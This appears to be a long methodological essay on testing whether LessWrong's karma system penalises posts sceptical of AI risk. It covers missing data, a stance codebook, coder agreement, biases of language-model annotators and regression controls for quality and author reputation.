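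A researcher could use the public log to check what moderators do by sorting rejected and accepted first posts by stance and comparing the rejection rates. They would still have to judge the posts' quality, and the log can't show what scores the rejected posts would have received. It also leaves out ordinary spam, which moderators handle separately.

Voting data can't include posts that people decided not to write. If the sceptics who got the worst reception stopped writing, the bias will seem smaller than it was. But the best sceptical writers may be the most likely to leave. The remaining sceptical posts would then be weaker on average, and an analyst who didn't adjust for quality could mistake their low scores for bias. Established users who stay but stop writing about AI can distort the data in the same ways.

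### Text written by language models

LessWrong's editor lets authors put text written by a language model in a block labelled with the model's name. A researcher who sorts posts by stance should treat these blocks separately, because the author may be quoting the model to disagree with it.

Not everyone labels text from a language model, and readers don't always notice it. One moderator has seen posts that were clearly low-quality model output reach about 20 karma. The moderator thinks more than three quarters of users would be making a mistake if they relied heavily on language models to write. The moderator was also more worried about the effect on the site's culture than two colleagues seemed to be.

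Sceptical posts could lose karma for their style if readers downvote posts that sound machine-written, newcomers are more likely to write that way, and sceptics are more often newcomers. Moderators may also reject the most obvious cases before anyone can vote on them. Posts from before people commonly wrote with language models avoid both problems, and could show whether a karma gap between sceptical and concerned posts already existed then.

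### Page views and individual votes

The query interface has a field for a post's view count, but it came back empty when FJehn requested it. Habryka explained that only administrators can see view counts. He worried that authors would treat views as a sign of quality and start writing to attract more. He had seen the figures himself and was confident that they were a poor guide to quality.

View counts would help show whether a post scored low because few people saw it. A post with 5 points from 10 votes may have had 100 readers, or it may have had 2,000, nearly all of whom left without voting. If links from other sites bring in many visitors who can't vote, the view count could mislead, and it would be better to count only readers with accounts.

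The standard data also don't show who cast each vote, so outsiders can't tell whether sceptical posts lose points because many readers dislike them or because a few established users cast strong downvotes. They can't test whether users with more karma are harsher on sceptical posts, either.

LessWrong's staff could test this directly by comparing the share of voters at each karma level who downvote sceptical and concerned posts, and by recalculating every score with each vote worth one point. If sceptical posts did much better in the recalculation and concerned posts didn't, vote weighting would explain part of the gap. The staff could also check whether the same few people downvote most sceptical posts, and whether authors visit the site less after a bad reception.

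The staff may also be able to tell how carefully voters read. The fields in *List of all items* include average reading time and, judging by their names, the number of visitors who stayed for at least ten seconds or five minutes. If the staff can match visits to votes, they could check whether people spend less time reading sceptical posts before downvoting them than they do with concerned posts. A quick downvote could still be fair, since some posts are obviously bad from the first paragraph.

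None of these records show why someone voted. A commenter on FJehn's analysis suggested that the EA Forum ask a random sample of voters for their reasons, as long as this didn't annoy people too much. LessWrong could do the same, though people who downvote a post because of its conclusion may sincerely believe they are objecting to its argument.

The team could publish much of this without naming anyone, for example by giving the number of upvotes and downvotes on each post from users in broad karma ranges. The top range would have to be wide, because so few people have more than 100,000 karma that a strong vote worth 13 points could almost identify the voter.

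## How can the stance of a post be coded?

LessWrong's database records a post's karma but not its stance, so somebody has to read the posts and label what each one argues, which social scientists call coding. Two labels, for and against AI doom, would not be enough, because several posts already mentioned fit neither.

Karnofsky criticised an AI safety organisation, Barnett and Besiroglu disputed when dangerous AI would arrive, and the user who blamed capitalism thought alignment was impossible. All of them contradicted something many LessWrong readers believed, but none said AI was safe.

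People who think AI is safe have very different reasons. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts these into five families. "Fizzlers" doubt that superintelligent AI will arrive, "how-skeptics" doubt that it could kill us, and "why-skeptics" doubt that it would have any reason to. "Solvabilists" expect researchers to make it safe, and "Anthropociders" would accept the end of humanity. LessWrong readers might be patient with solvabilists and scornful of fizzlers, and a single average for all sceptics would hide that difference.

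Replacing the two categories with a scale doesn't help much. In one analysis of prominent EA Forum authors, GPT-5.5 scored posts on 41 features, including an "AI doom axis" from 1 to 10. The instructions assigned 8 to 10 to posts that gave a high probability of doom, called for stopping AI, or treated its early arrival as a fact. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years and expects it to go well therefore belongs at both ends of the scale. A score of 5 meant no signal, so a post that carefully weighed both sides could get the same score as one about malaria nets.

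### A draft codebook

A codebook is a set of written instructions that tells coders which label to use. The draft below asks about five claims separately.

| Claim | Statement to compare with the post |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | There is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. |
| Timing | AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can will arrive within ten years of the post's date. |
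| Alignment | Present methods will probably fail to make much more capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. |
| Policy | Governments or companies should slow or stop the development of more capable AI. |
| Organisations | The leading AI safety organisations are competent and honest. |

For each statement, the coder records a direction and a strength. A post gets +2 if it argues for the statement and +1 if it only mentions the statement with approval or takes it for granted. It gets −2 if it argues against the statement and −1 if it rejects the statement in passing. A zero means the post discusses the statement without taking a side, and a blank means the post doesn't discuss it.

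Strength measures how much the post argues for a claim, not how sure the author is. If the author gives a probability, the coder records it in a separate column. The 10% threshold in the first row is arbitrary, but without a number, one coder might treat a 20% chance of extinction as alarming and another as reassuring.

In the first four rows, a plus means the post expresses concern about AI risk. In the last row, a plus or a minus can go with either view, because people criticise safety organisations both for exaggerating the danger and for adding to it. An analyst should therefore report that row separately and never add the five codes together.

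Coders should also read each post to the end and code the author's own view, ignoring opinions the author quotes in order to rebut them. If the author's view is unclear, they should code what an ordinary reader would take the post to be saying, since voters can only respond to that.

### Trying it on three posts

Two posts from November 2025 make a good first test. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that current models are honest and well-meaning, that more training has made them better at following their developers' intentions, and that existing tools will probably suffice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also thinks that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but says that researchers have mostly met the easy versions of the problem so far, because people can still check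 what today's models do and misbehaving models are bad at hiding it.

| Claim | Garriga-Alonso | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −2 for loss of control, +1 for other causes | +1 |
| Timing | blank | blank |
| Alignment | −2 | +2 |
| Policy | blank | blank |
| Organisations | −1 or 0 | blank |

The trial showed that the codebook's single row for catastrophe is too broad. Garriga-Alonso rejects the classic story in which people lose control of AI, but says the world's biggest remaining problems include bioterrorism, permanent dictatorship and economic forces that destroy everything of value. The row should therefore become two, one for loss of control and one for all other catastrophes.

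The organisations row is also hard to code. Garriga-Alonso writes that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger, which criticises safety researchers in general. But the same post describes everyone the author knows at one safety organisation as a paragon of integrity. One coder might reasonably enter −1 and another 0.

Hubinger's post shows why probabilities need their own column. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways training could produce a misaligned AI, and put the chance of each being catastrophic at 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. Hubinger has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. Together these figures exceed the 10% threshold, but an author with the same figures could have written a post arguing that we will probably be fine.

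The third post is harder to place because Grace (2022) criticised an argument for AI risk without denying the risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists "holes" in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. The title and contents look sceptical, but Grace wrote in the introduction, which a user of another forum copied into *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, that a gap in the argument is "not necessarily unfillable" and that Grace might even think a given one can probably be filled.

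A strict coder would enter 0 for catastrophe, and one who went by the post's list of objections would enter −2. The best answer under the draft rules is probably −1, because ordinary readers would think the post makes doom look less likely. At least one prominent reader, Nate Soares, treated it as a statement of Grace's opinions, answering several of its points and adding a cheer for people who say what they think. The codebook needs a rule for such posts, and the analyst should check whether the results change when they are left out.

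### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the codebook and disagree on half the posts, the labels depend more on who assigned them than on what the posts say. The simplest check is the percentage of posts on which the two coders agree, but this can be misleadingly high when one label is rare.

Suppose two coders each read 100 posts and call ten of them sceptical. They agree that four posts are sceptical and that 84 are concerned, so they agree on 88% of the sample. But if they had handed out their labels at random, at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of posts. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance:

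κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This describes the coders' agreement more fairly than the 88% does, since they agreed on only four of the 16 posts that either of them called sceptical. If each coder had called half of the posts sceptical, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76.

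Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more coders. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can also treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one, which suits a scale from −2 to +2. There is no settled standard for a good score. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) calls kappas of 0.40 to 0.47 "moderate agreement". According to *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), Krippendorff is stricter about alpha, regarding anything below 0.67 as poor and anything above 0.8 as satisfactory.

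People often find stance hard to code. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the same 200 texts on a stance scale. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating only 54.5% of the time, but were within one point of each other 90.6% of the time. They put the text on the same side 75.9% of the time, which is the most worrying figure for a comparison of sceptical and concerned posts.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the labels were right, because coders with the same outlook can make the same mistakes. Two LessWrong regulars might agree that a 15% chance of extinction is a mild opinion, and two newcomers might agree that it's extreme. A sensible study would recruit some coders who worry about AI doom and some who don't.

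### A study that sorted posts by similarity

LessWrong posts are long, and coding 2,000 of them by hand would take one person 500 hours at 15 minutes each. In a study posted on LessWrong, researchers avoided most of this work by having a program compare each post with sample sentences. They wanted to know how the discussion of AI risk changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT and the year after, and sorted 884 of them into posts about "abstract" risk, meaning future threats such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and posts about "tangible" risk, meaning the misuse of existing systems, for instance to write malware.

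The researchers identified these two kinds, abstract and tangible, by closely reading a small number of posts and comments. They then wrote 32 sample sentences for each. One abstract sentence was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", and one tangible sentence said that people can trick ChatGPT into producing harmful content. A program turned the sentences and posts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It split long posts into pieces and averaged the results. A post's score for each kind gave 70% of the weight to its similarity to the closest sample sentence and 30% to its average similarity to all 32. Each post went into the category with the higher score.

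By this method, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. A more cautious analysis placed posts on a spectrum between the two kinds and excluded those the program had matched only weakly, which left 55% of the sample. It still found a shift of 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. The study didn't test whether either kind of post earned more karma.

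To check the program, three people coded 40 of the posts by hand and then discussed them until they agreed on a final answer. The program matched that answer for 85% of the posts. The coders' original labels agreed with each other 80.1% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.615. (These two figures don't quite fit together, since with only two labels 80.1% agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.602. Perhaps the coders had a third option or skipped a few posts.)

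The program's 85% can't be directly compared with the agreement among humans, which the researchers said it "notably exceeded". The program was checked against a settled answer, while the coders were checked against one another, so a mistake by either coder could lower their agreement. Two coders who were each right 89% of the time, and erred independently, would agree on only about 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of posts. So the individual coders may well have been more accurate than the program.

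The researchers found that few posts belonged clearly to one kind of risk. Many discussed both, and the coders struggled to choose. When the researchers counted every post, 94% of authors appeared to have written about both kinds, but only 2.3% did when they counted just the most clear-cut posts. They concluded that the two kinds were ends of a spectrum and that forcing a choice would misrepresent the discussion. The same is probably true of stance, which is a reason to record its strength and allow scores of zero.

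These categories are wrong for studying bias, though, because they sort posts by the kind of risk discussed, not by whether the writer thinks the risk is real. A post that predicts death by nanobots is abstract, and so is a post that explains why nanobots could never kill us. A post that calls tricking ChatGPT a trivial problem would count as being about tangible risk, and so would a post that says it will lead to mass murder.

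New sample sentences might not solve this, because a sentence and its denial share a subject and most of their words. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger both discuss models that cheat in training or pretend to be aligned, and both praise Claude 3 Opus. A program that measures similarity would probably put their posts close together even though they disagree about how hard alignment is. Averaging over a long post makes the stance even harder to detect, since the author's conclusion may take up only a few sentences.

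### Language models as coders

A language model is a more promising coder than a similarity score because it can follow a codebook and tell an argument from its rebuttal. In the 884-post study, an old model got most posts wrong. The researchers expected newer models to do much better but lacked the computing power to run them.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to code opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model separately analysed each guest's remarks, then an OpenAI model compared their answers with the source and made the final choice. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions with their supporting premises, and labelled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on one to three topics. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral.

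Labelling by topic is close to what a study of LessWrong needs. The models also sorted premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists were over causes or forecasts. This is a good reason to code timing and alignment separately from catastrophe, because people can reach the same conclusion about catastrophe from different beliefs about timing or alignment.

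Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests that the summaries are accurate, but an accurate summary can still be given the wrong stance label. Podcast guests also have an interviewer to press them for their opinion, while someone writing a LessWrong post can leave theirs vague.

Language models seem to have trouble with the same texts as people. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a research review, describes one comparison in which models often failed where human coders also struggled. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among the human coders was the best predictor of whether a model would match them. In *Framing the Narrative*, the models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79, about the same as the 0.77 for people. So a model may do well on Hubinger's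 post and badly on Grace's, and an average accuracy for all posts would not show the difference.

Mistaking a text's mood for its stance is more typical of models than of human coders. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that two models without special training linked positive or negative wording in election coverage to political ideology, while human coders showed no significant link. The paper warns of errors on balanced articles whose tone runs against their position. A model could make the same error on a gloomy essay arguing that fear of AI distracts from real problems. Models can also misread irony. In an analysis of posts about AI on two social networks, GPT-5 sometimes cited a joke as evidence for the opposite of what its writer meant.

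A model also has its own answer to the question it is coding, judging by *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That 10% is also the threshold in the draft codebook. It is unknown whether a model's own estimate affects how it labels other people's opinions, but it would be easy to compare the labels of models that give high and low estimates.

### What coders should not know

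Coders should never see a post's karma before they label it. Suppose there are 400 clearly sceptical posts, 400 clearly concerned ones and 200 ambiguous ones, and that each group averages 30 points. Half of the ambiguous posts scored 10 and half scored 50. A coder who believes that LessWrong punishes scepticism might, without meaning to, label the low-scoring ambiguous posts sceptical and the high-scoring ones concerned. The sceptical group would then average 26 points and the concerned group 34, even if there were no bias in the voting.

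Seeing the author's name can also bias the coding. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated an earlier experiment in which people had coded 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with party names added at random. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration when it carried the Green Party's name than when it carried no name. For four language models from 2023 and 2024, the rise was 46 points. Only the names of parties at either extreme affected people's coding, but the names of moderate parties affected the models' coding too.

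In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked models how far they agreed with various statements. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when told the author was "a person", and at 0% when told it was "a person from China". Rating agreement is a different task from coding a post's stance, but the example shows how much a few words about the author can change a model's answer.

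Seeing the author's name could bias how a coder reads an ambiguous LessWrong post, towards "concerned" if the name is Yudkowsky's and towards "sceptical" if it is Barnett's. The people who scored EA Forum posts with GPT-5.5 told the model not to use prior knowledge of the author, but they included the name in the prompt, along with the post's karma "for your reference". They also asked for grades of rigour and originality in the same prompt, and the karma could have influenced those too. It would have been safer to leave out both the name and the karma.

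They also cut each post off after 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words. The list of remaining existential risks in Garriga-Alonso's post comes after that point, so a model given only the shortened text would have no basis for the +1.

A model may be able to tell who wrote a post even when the name is hidden. Hubinger's opening sentence mentions an internal audience at Anthropic, and a well-known post may be in the model's training data. Coders can remove clues like this from the text, then run the model on a sample with the real name, a false name and no name to see whether the labels change.

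### Positions that have shifted

Some opinions have a different standing now than they did in 2022, even when they are worded the same way. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that not building dangerous machines was "worthy of at least consideration". AI Impacts (2022), the research group that published the essay, introduced it as a reply to "18 or so reasons to reflexively dismiss slowing down AI". Evidently Grace expected resistance from people who were already worried about AI. One EA Forum user wanted the site to feature the essay but was still slightly opposed to slowing down.

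A later analysis of influential AI accounts on Twitter found a camp that wanted an immediate international halt. This is only indirect evidence about LessWrong, but it suggests that a post against slowing down could have expressed the majority view in 2022 and a minority view a few years later. If coders labelled such posts "sceptical" throughout, their average score would combine posts that most readers agreed with and posts that most readers disagreed with.

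The use of phrases has also changed. In 2020 the post *Alignment By Default* put the chance that ordinary progress in AI would produce aligned systems without any special effort at about 10%. Five years later Garriga-Alonso used almost the same phrase for something that was already happening. A search for "alignment by default" would find both, and a coder who knew only the later use might mark the 2020 post as sceptical. The draft codebook gives that post a plus for alignment because it rated this good outcome as unlikely.

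To avoid this problem, coders should record what a post claims and decide separately which claims were unpopular in which year. The timing statement therefore counts from the post's date. Coders should also use the earliest version of the text they can find. For example, Garriga-Alonso later edited a footnote to call part of it naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post", and the first voters did not see that concession.

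### What coding errors do to a result

Suppose coders label 85% of sceptical posts and 85% of concerned posts correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated to karma. The measured karma gap between the two groups would be too small by much more than 15%, because each mistake takes a post out of one group and puts it into the other.

Let M be the average karma of the truly concerned posts and D the true gap, so that the truly sceptical posts average M − D. Let s be the share of posts coded sceptical that really are sceptical, and c the share of posts coded concerned that really are concerned. The first group then averages M − sD, and the second averages M − (1 − c)D. Subtracting one from the other gives

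measured gap = D × (s + c − 1)

With 500 sceptical and 500 concerned posts, the coders put 425 sceptical posts and 75 concerned ones in the sceptical group, so s = 425/500 = 0.85. By symmetry, c is also 0.85. The measured gap is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 times the true gap.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 posts are sceptical. The coders correctly label 85 of them, but they also mislabel 135 (15%) of the 900 concerned posts as sceptical. The group coded sceptical has 220 posts, most of them concerned, and s = 85/220 = 0.386. The other group has 765 concerned posts and 15 sceptical ones, so c = 765/780 = 0.981. The measured gap is 0.386 + 0.981 − 1 = 0.367, or about 37% of the true one. A real penalty of 10 points would be measured as less than 4 points. If scores vary equally within both groups, an analyst would need about four times as many posts to detect the gap as reliably as with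 perfect labels.

Dividing the measured gap by 0.367 would recover the true gap, but only if the coder's accuracy is known well, and 40 hand-coded posts are too few to establish it. If 34 of 40 labels are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, and a measured gap of 3.7 points could come from a true gap of 6 points or of more than 20. A random sample of 40 would also contain only about four sceptical posts, too few to estimate the accuracy for that group well. The accuracy across all posts can't be used instead, because a coder who labelled every post "concerned" would be right 90% of the time while getting every sceptical post wrong.

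All this assumes that the mistakes are random. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives the example of a program that detects toxic comments with 92% accuracy, but wrongly flagged comments more often if they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels to study which comments were toxic, they found a small link between toxicity and the number of likes. The link disappeared when they used human labels. They explain that random mistakes shrink a simple gap but can push a result in any direction once the analysis includes other variables, and that systematic mistakes can do so in either case. If a model tends to label rude posts as sceptical, and readers dislike rudeness, the analyst will find a penalty for scepticism that doesn't exist.

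Analysts can also mislead themselves by choosing among models and instructions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk was 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for classifying ideology with some settings. Missed effects were more common than false ones, but an analyst free to pick the model and the wording could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Those models are now old, and current ones should make fewer mistakes, but analysts can still choose the model and wording that give the result they want. Researchers studying LessWrong should therefore settle on the model and instructions before comparing the labels with karma.

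Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave better protection against false positives than a much larger number from models. But 100 labels would be too few to detect a modest gap on LessWrong, especially if only ten of the posts were sceptical. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling everything with a program, having people label a sample, and using that sample in a statistical model to correct for the program's mistakes, including systematic ones.

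When sceptical posts are rare, another, simpler fix is for people to reread every post that the first coder called sceptical. In the example with 1,000 posts, they would reread 220 and move the 135 mistakes back to the concerned group. If they made no errors, the sceptical group would contain only sceptical posts, the concerned group would contain only 15 misplaced posts out of 915, and the measured gap would rise from 37% to 98% of the true one. The 15 missed posts would probably be mild or ambiguous ones like Grace's, so the result would apply mainly to open scepticism.

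## How can quality and author reputation be controlled for?

Once coders have labelled each post's stance, an analyst can compare the karma of sceptical and concerned posts. But the two groups differ in other ways, such as who wrote the posts and how good they are. Analysts usually handle this with a regression, which estimates how much karma is associated with each feature of a post when the others stay the same.

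### The regression

A simple version for LessWrong would be

karma = α + β × sceptical + author + month + topic + γ × quality + error

where "sceptical" is 1 for a sceptical post and 0 for a concerned one.

- α is a starting score that applies to every post.
- β is the number of points that go with a sceptical stance. If readers penalise scepticism, β is negative, and the stance bias is −β.
- The author term is a separate number for each writer. It covers whatever stays constant about them, such as their fame and usual style.
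- The month term allows for changes in the number of readers and the weight of their votes.
- The topic term allows for the fact that some subjects, such as AI policy, may attract more votes than others.
- γ is the number of points that go with one extra point on a quality scale.
- The error is everything else, including luck.

Suppose the baseline score α is 10, the effect of scepticism β is −6, and each point of quality adds γ = 4. If a sceptical post has a quality grade of 7, and its author adds 25 points, its month adds 8 and its topic subtracts 5, its expected score is 10 − 6 + 25 + 8 − 5 + 4 × 7 = 60. An otherwise identical post that expressed concern about AI doom would have an expected score of 66.

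A single β may miss a stance effect that changes with quality. The designer of LessWrong's rate limits thought that there was such an effect, with readers punishing weak contrarian posts and rewarding strong ones. If the effect were −20 + 4 × quality, a sceptical post graded 2 would lose 12 points and one graded 8 would gain 12. An analyst who estimated only the average effect could find no bias.

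Adding more controls doesn't always help. If the topic controls include a tag that only sceptical posts carry, the tag's coefficient will capture the penalty and β won't measure it. The number of comments is also a bad control, because votes affect how many people see a post and comment on it.

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used a larger regression of this kind to find out which features of a post's wording earn approval on Reddit. The study started with 11 million posts from 100 communities, published between May and September 2020, and controlled for the author's record, the community, the day and the hour. More readable posts did better, while each standard deviation increase in toxic language lowered the odds of a high score by about 5%. A study of LessWrong could use the same approach to test stance on AI doom instead of wording.

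The method assumes that, after these controls, no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score. Nobody can test this directly, but Goyal and colleagues estimated that a hidden factor would have to be stronger than any they had measured to eliminate their main results. For stance on LessWrong, the quality of the argument is an obvious candidate for such a factor.

Analysts can also control for time and topic by comparing posts in pairs. Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022), in *Judging a Book by Its Cover*, paired posts that appeared in the same Reddit community within 30 minutes of each other. They trained a model to predict from the titles alone which post had scored higher. Its accuracy was 58% in a community for funny posts and 76% in one about relationships, compared with 50% for random guessing. They used only pairs with a clear winner, so the model would probably do worse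 on closer ones.

LessWrong has too few posts to pair ones published within 30 minutes of each other, but an analyst could match a sceptical post with a concerned one on the same topic from the same week. Weissburg and colleagues chose not to control for the author, because Reddit users don't follow particular people much. That would be a mistake on LessWrong, where regular readers know many of the authors by name.

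Their result also raises the question of whether to control for titles. Readers can see the author's stance from a title like "Why AI won't kill us" before they open the post, so controlling for its wording would remove part of any stance bias from the estimate. It seems better to control only for features that titles on either side of the debate could have, such as length or sarcasm.

### Negative and very high scores

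A few LessWrong posts score in the hundreds, but most score far less, so a single post can distort a group's average. In a group of 40 posts, Christiano's 777-point post alone would contribute about 19 points to the average. Reddit scores are similarly skewed. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) found that slightly more than half of Reddit comments had exactly one point, meaning that nobody but the author had voted, while a few had very high scores.

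Economists often deal with skewed numbers such as incomes by taking logarithms, but zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Dropping posts with zero or negative scores would exclude the ones critics complain about most. Adding a constant such as 50 to every score avoids this, but the result depends on the constant chosen.

The inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(k + √(k² + 1)) for a score of k, is a popular substitute that behaves like a logarithm for large scores and also accepts negative ones. But it stretches the scale around zero so much that a rise from −10 to 10 counts for as much as a rise from 10 to 4,030. A handful of posts near zero could therefore decide the result.

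Ranking posts within each month avoids both problems. Researchers could also replace the score with a yes-or-no measure. Goyal and colleagues recorded whether a post was in the top quarter for its community and month, and compared those posts with ones from the bottom half. A study of LessWrong should also measure whether a post is in the bottom quarter, since voters could be generous to the best sceptical posts and harsh to the rest. A median regression would show what happens to a typical post.

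Comparing the ranks with the gap in points also helps. If there is a large gap in average points but none in ranks, a few very popular posts are probably responsible.

### Comparing authors with themselves

The author term means that the regression compares each writer's sceptical posts with the same writer's concerned ones. Suppose there are three authors and each number in the table is the average of ten posts:

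| Author | Sceptical posts | Concerned posts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 |
| B | 5 | none |
| C | none | 70 |

Sceptical posts average 27.5 points and concerned posts 65, a raw gap of 37.5. The same-author gap is 10, and it comes entirely from A. B's posts may have scored 5 because readers dislike scepticism or because B writes badly. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because a 10-point penalty on posts that would otherwise have scored 15 produces the same scores as no penalty on posts that would have scored 5 anyway. For the same reason, C's posts can't help to estimate the penalty, although B's and C's posts can still help to estimate the month and topic terms.

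This removes the effect of fame and habitual rudeness without the need to measure them. But it leaves few authors to study, because the 2026 dataset averages fewer than seven posts per named author across all subjects, and many people who write about AI presumably argue only one side.

People who argue both sides may also be unusual. A respected safety researcher who publishes one sceptical post may get a friendlier hearing than a newcomer who is sceptical from the start. Someone who wrote a single sceptical post, lost karma and left doesn't count towards the estimate, though critics worry about this kind of person. So a small gap between the scores of an author's sceptical posts and their other posts would show only that readers are fair to people who have argued both sides.

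Comparing posts by the same author can still mislead. People may put more work into a post when they expect a hostile reception, which would hide a bias. They may also become better known over time, so if an author was worried in 2020 and sceptical by 2026, the later posts would benefit from a stronger reputation. Comparing posts written within a year or two of each other helps. If a sceptical post annoys readers so much that they also downvote the author's next concerned post, both scores fall and the gap between them understates any bias.

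### Why past karma can hide a bias

An analyst could drop the author term and control instead for the karma each author had earned before the post appeared, which would keep authors who write only one kind of post in the analysis. LessWrong's database gives only an author's current total, so the analyst would have to add up the scores of the author's earlier posts and comments.

Goyal and colleagues similarly used the two weeks before their main period to measure each author's average score, posting rate and rate of removals by moderators. In a regression with these controls and the account's age, people whose accounts were less than 90 days old still had about 6% lower odds of a high score. This small handicap would lower a 25% chance to about 24%. But the study included only authors who had posted during those two weeks, so it provides little evidence about people posting for the first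 time.

Past karma comes from past votes, so if readers have always been biased against sceptics, the control already includes that bias. Suppose two authors have each written 20 posts and earned 500 karma. The concerned author's posts deserved 25 points each and got them. The sceptic loses 10 points to bias on every post, so the sceptic's posts must have deserved 35 each. If each author's next post is as good as their earlier ones, both posts will score 25. An analyst who compares authors with equal karma will see no gap, even though bias took 10 points off the sceptic's post.

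A perfect measure of quality would solve this problem by showing that the sceptic's post was better. With a poor measure, past karma serves as a proxy for both the author's fame and ability, and it understates the ability of anyone whom voters have treated unfairly. Dev and colleagues note that reputation also reinforces itself, because early upvotes make later ones more likely.

An experiment about gender shows how misleading equal reputations can be. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted original questions on a large mathematics forum from accounts they had created. Half of the questions came from new accounts. The rest came from accounts whose reputation the researchers had built up to the forum's top quarter before randomly assigning them male or female usernames. Questions under female names got fewer upvotes than those under male names when the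 accounts were new, but did better when the accounts were established.

Bohren and colleagues suggest that some users know women are held to a higher standard and infer that a woman with a good reputation must be especially able. Someone who studied only the established accounts would have concluded that the forum favoured women. Similarly, if LessWrong readers warmly welcome a sceptic with 10,000 karma, that is poor evidence of how they treat unknown sceptics.

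The researchers also posted answers from new accounts and found no significant gender gap. The forum's guidelines tell users to judge an answer by whether it is correct, but a question by vaguer standards, such as whether it is interesting. The result fits a bias based on beliefs about women's ability better than one based on a dislike of rewarding women, because beliefs about ability matter less when quality is easy to check. If stance bias works the same way, it should be smaller for posts that report an experiment than for speculative essays, and an analyst could test this.

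One way to reduce the problem is to count only the karma an author earned on subjects other than AI, where voters had less reason to reward or punish the author's stance on AI doom. This control works badly for people who joined to argue about AI, so it makes sense to run the regression with and without it and report both.

An author's reputation may matter more in some communities than in others. Jaech and colleagues measured reputation on Reddit with a "k-index", modelled on the academic citation index so that a few very popular comments can't inflate it. The participant with the highest k-index had written the top comment in 9.3% of discussions in a science community, but in only 0.3% of discussions about politics.

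These rates are low even compared with chance. The politics discussions had about 24 comments on average, so a random comment from a discussion of that length would be the top one about 4% of the time. But Reddit is enormous and most of its users don't know each other, so an author's reputation could affect votes more on LessWrong, which is smaller.

### Grading quality

Having experts grade thousands of posts would be slow and expensive, so language models are an obvious alternative. Alejandro Botas tried this on the EA Forum and reported the results in a joint article with Brooks. He had a model grade every fourth post since the start of 2024 from 1 to 10, using a written rubric and relevant context from earlier posts.

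The rubrics covered six qualities:

- value, or how much the information would matter if it were accurate
- cooperativeness, which includes being easy to follow and explaining enough
- the quality of the reasoning
- the quality of the empirical evidence
- precision, meaning the right amount of detail for the reader
- overall epistemic quality, which combines the others

Botas found a rubric for accuracy hard to put into practice, so did not use one. This could help a study of stance bias, since grading accuracy would require the model to decide who is right about AI doom. The model also graded other features, including the author's fame, how much debate a post would provoke and how clickable its title was.

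Botas first compared the grades with karma and found a positive correlation. Grades matched karma more closely when they came from more capable models, or from the same model given more careful instructions. Botas took this as a sign that the grades partly track real quality, but called karma a flawed stand-in for quality and said that grades from philosophers would be a better test.

There are other possible explanations for the correlation. A post's text can reveal who wrote it, and the model may give higher grades to well-known authors. The models might also have seen the scores in training, but that explanation is unlikely because the correlation was about the same for posts published after their training data ended. One reader suspected that the model was rewarding a certain tone or complex language, which voters may like too. Another pointed out that the model had given an especially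 high grade to a news update with job listings.

The reply to the first reader was that the quality grades matched karma more closely than they matched the number of comments, while the controversy grades did the opposite. So the model wasn't just giving each post a single grade under different names. But this doesn't show that it judges sceptical and concerned arguments by the same standard.

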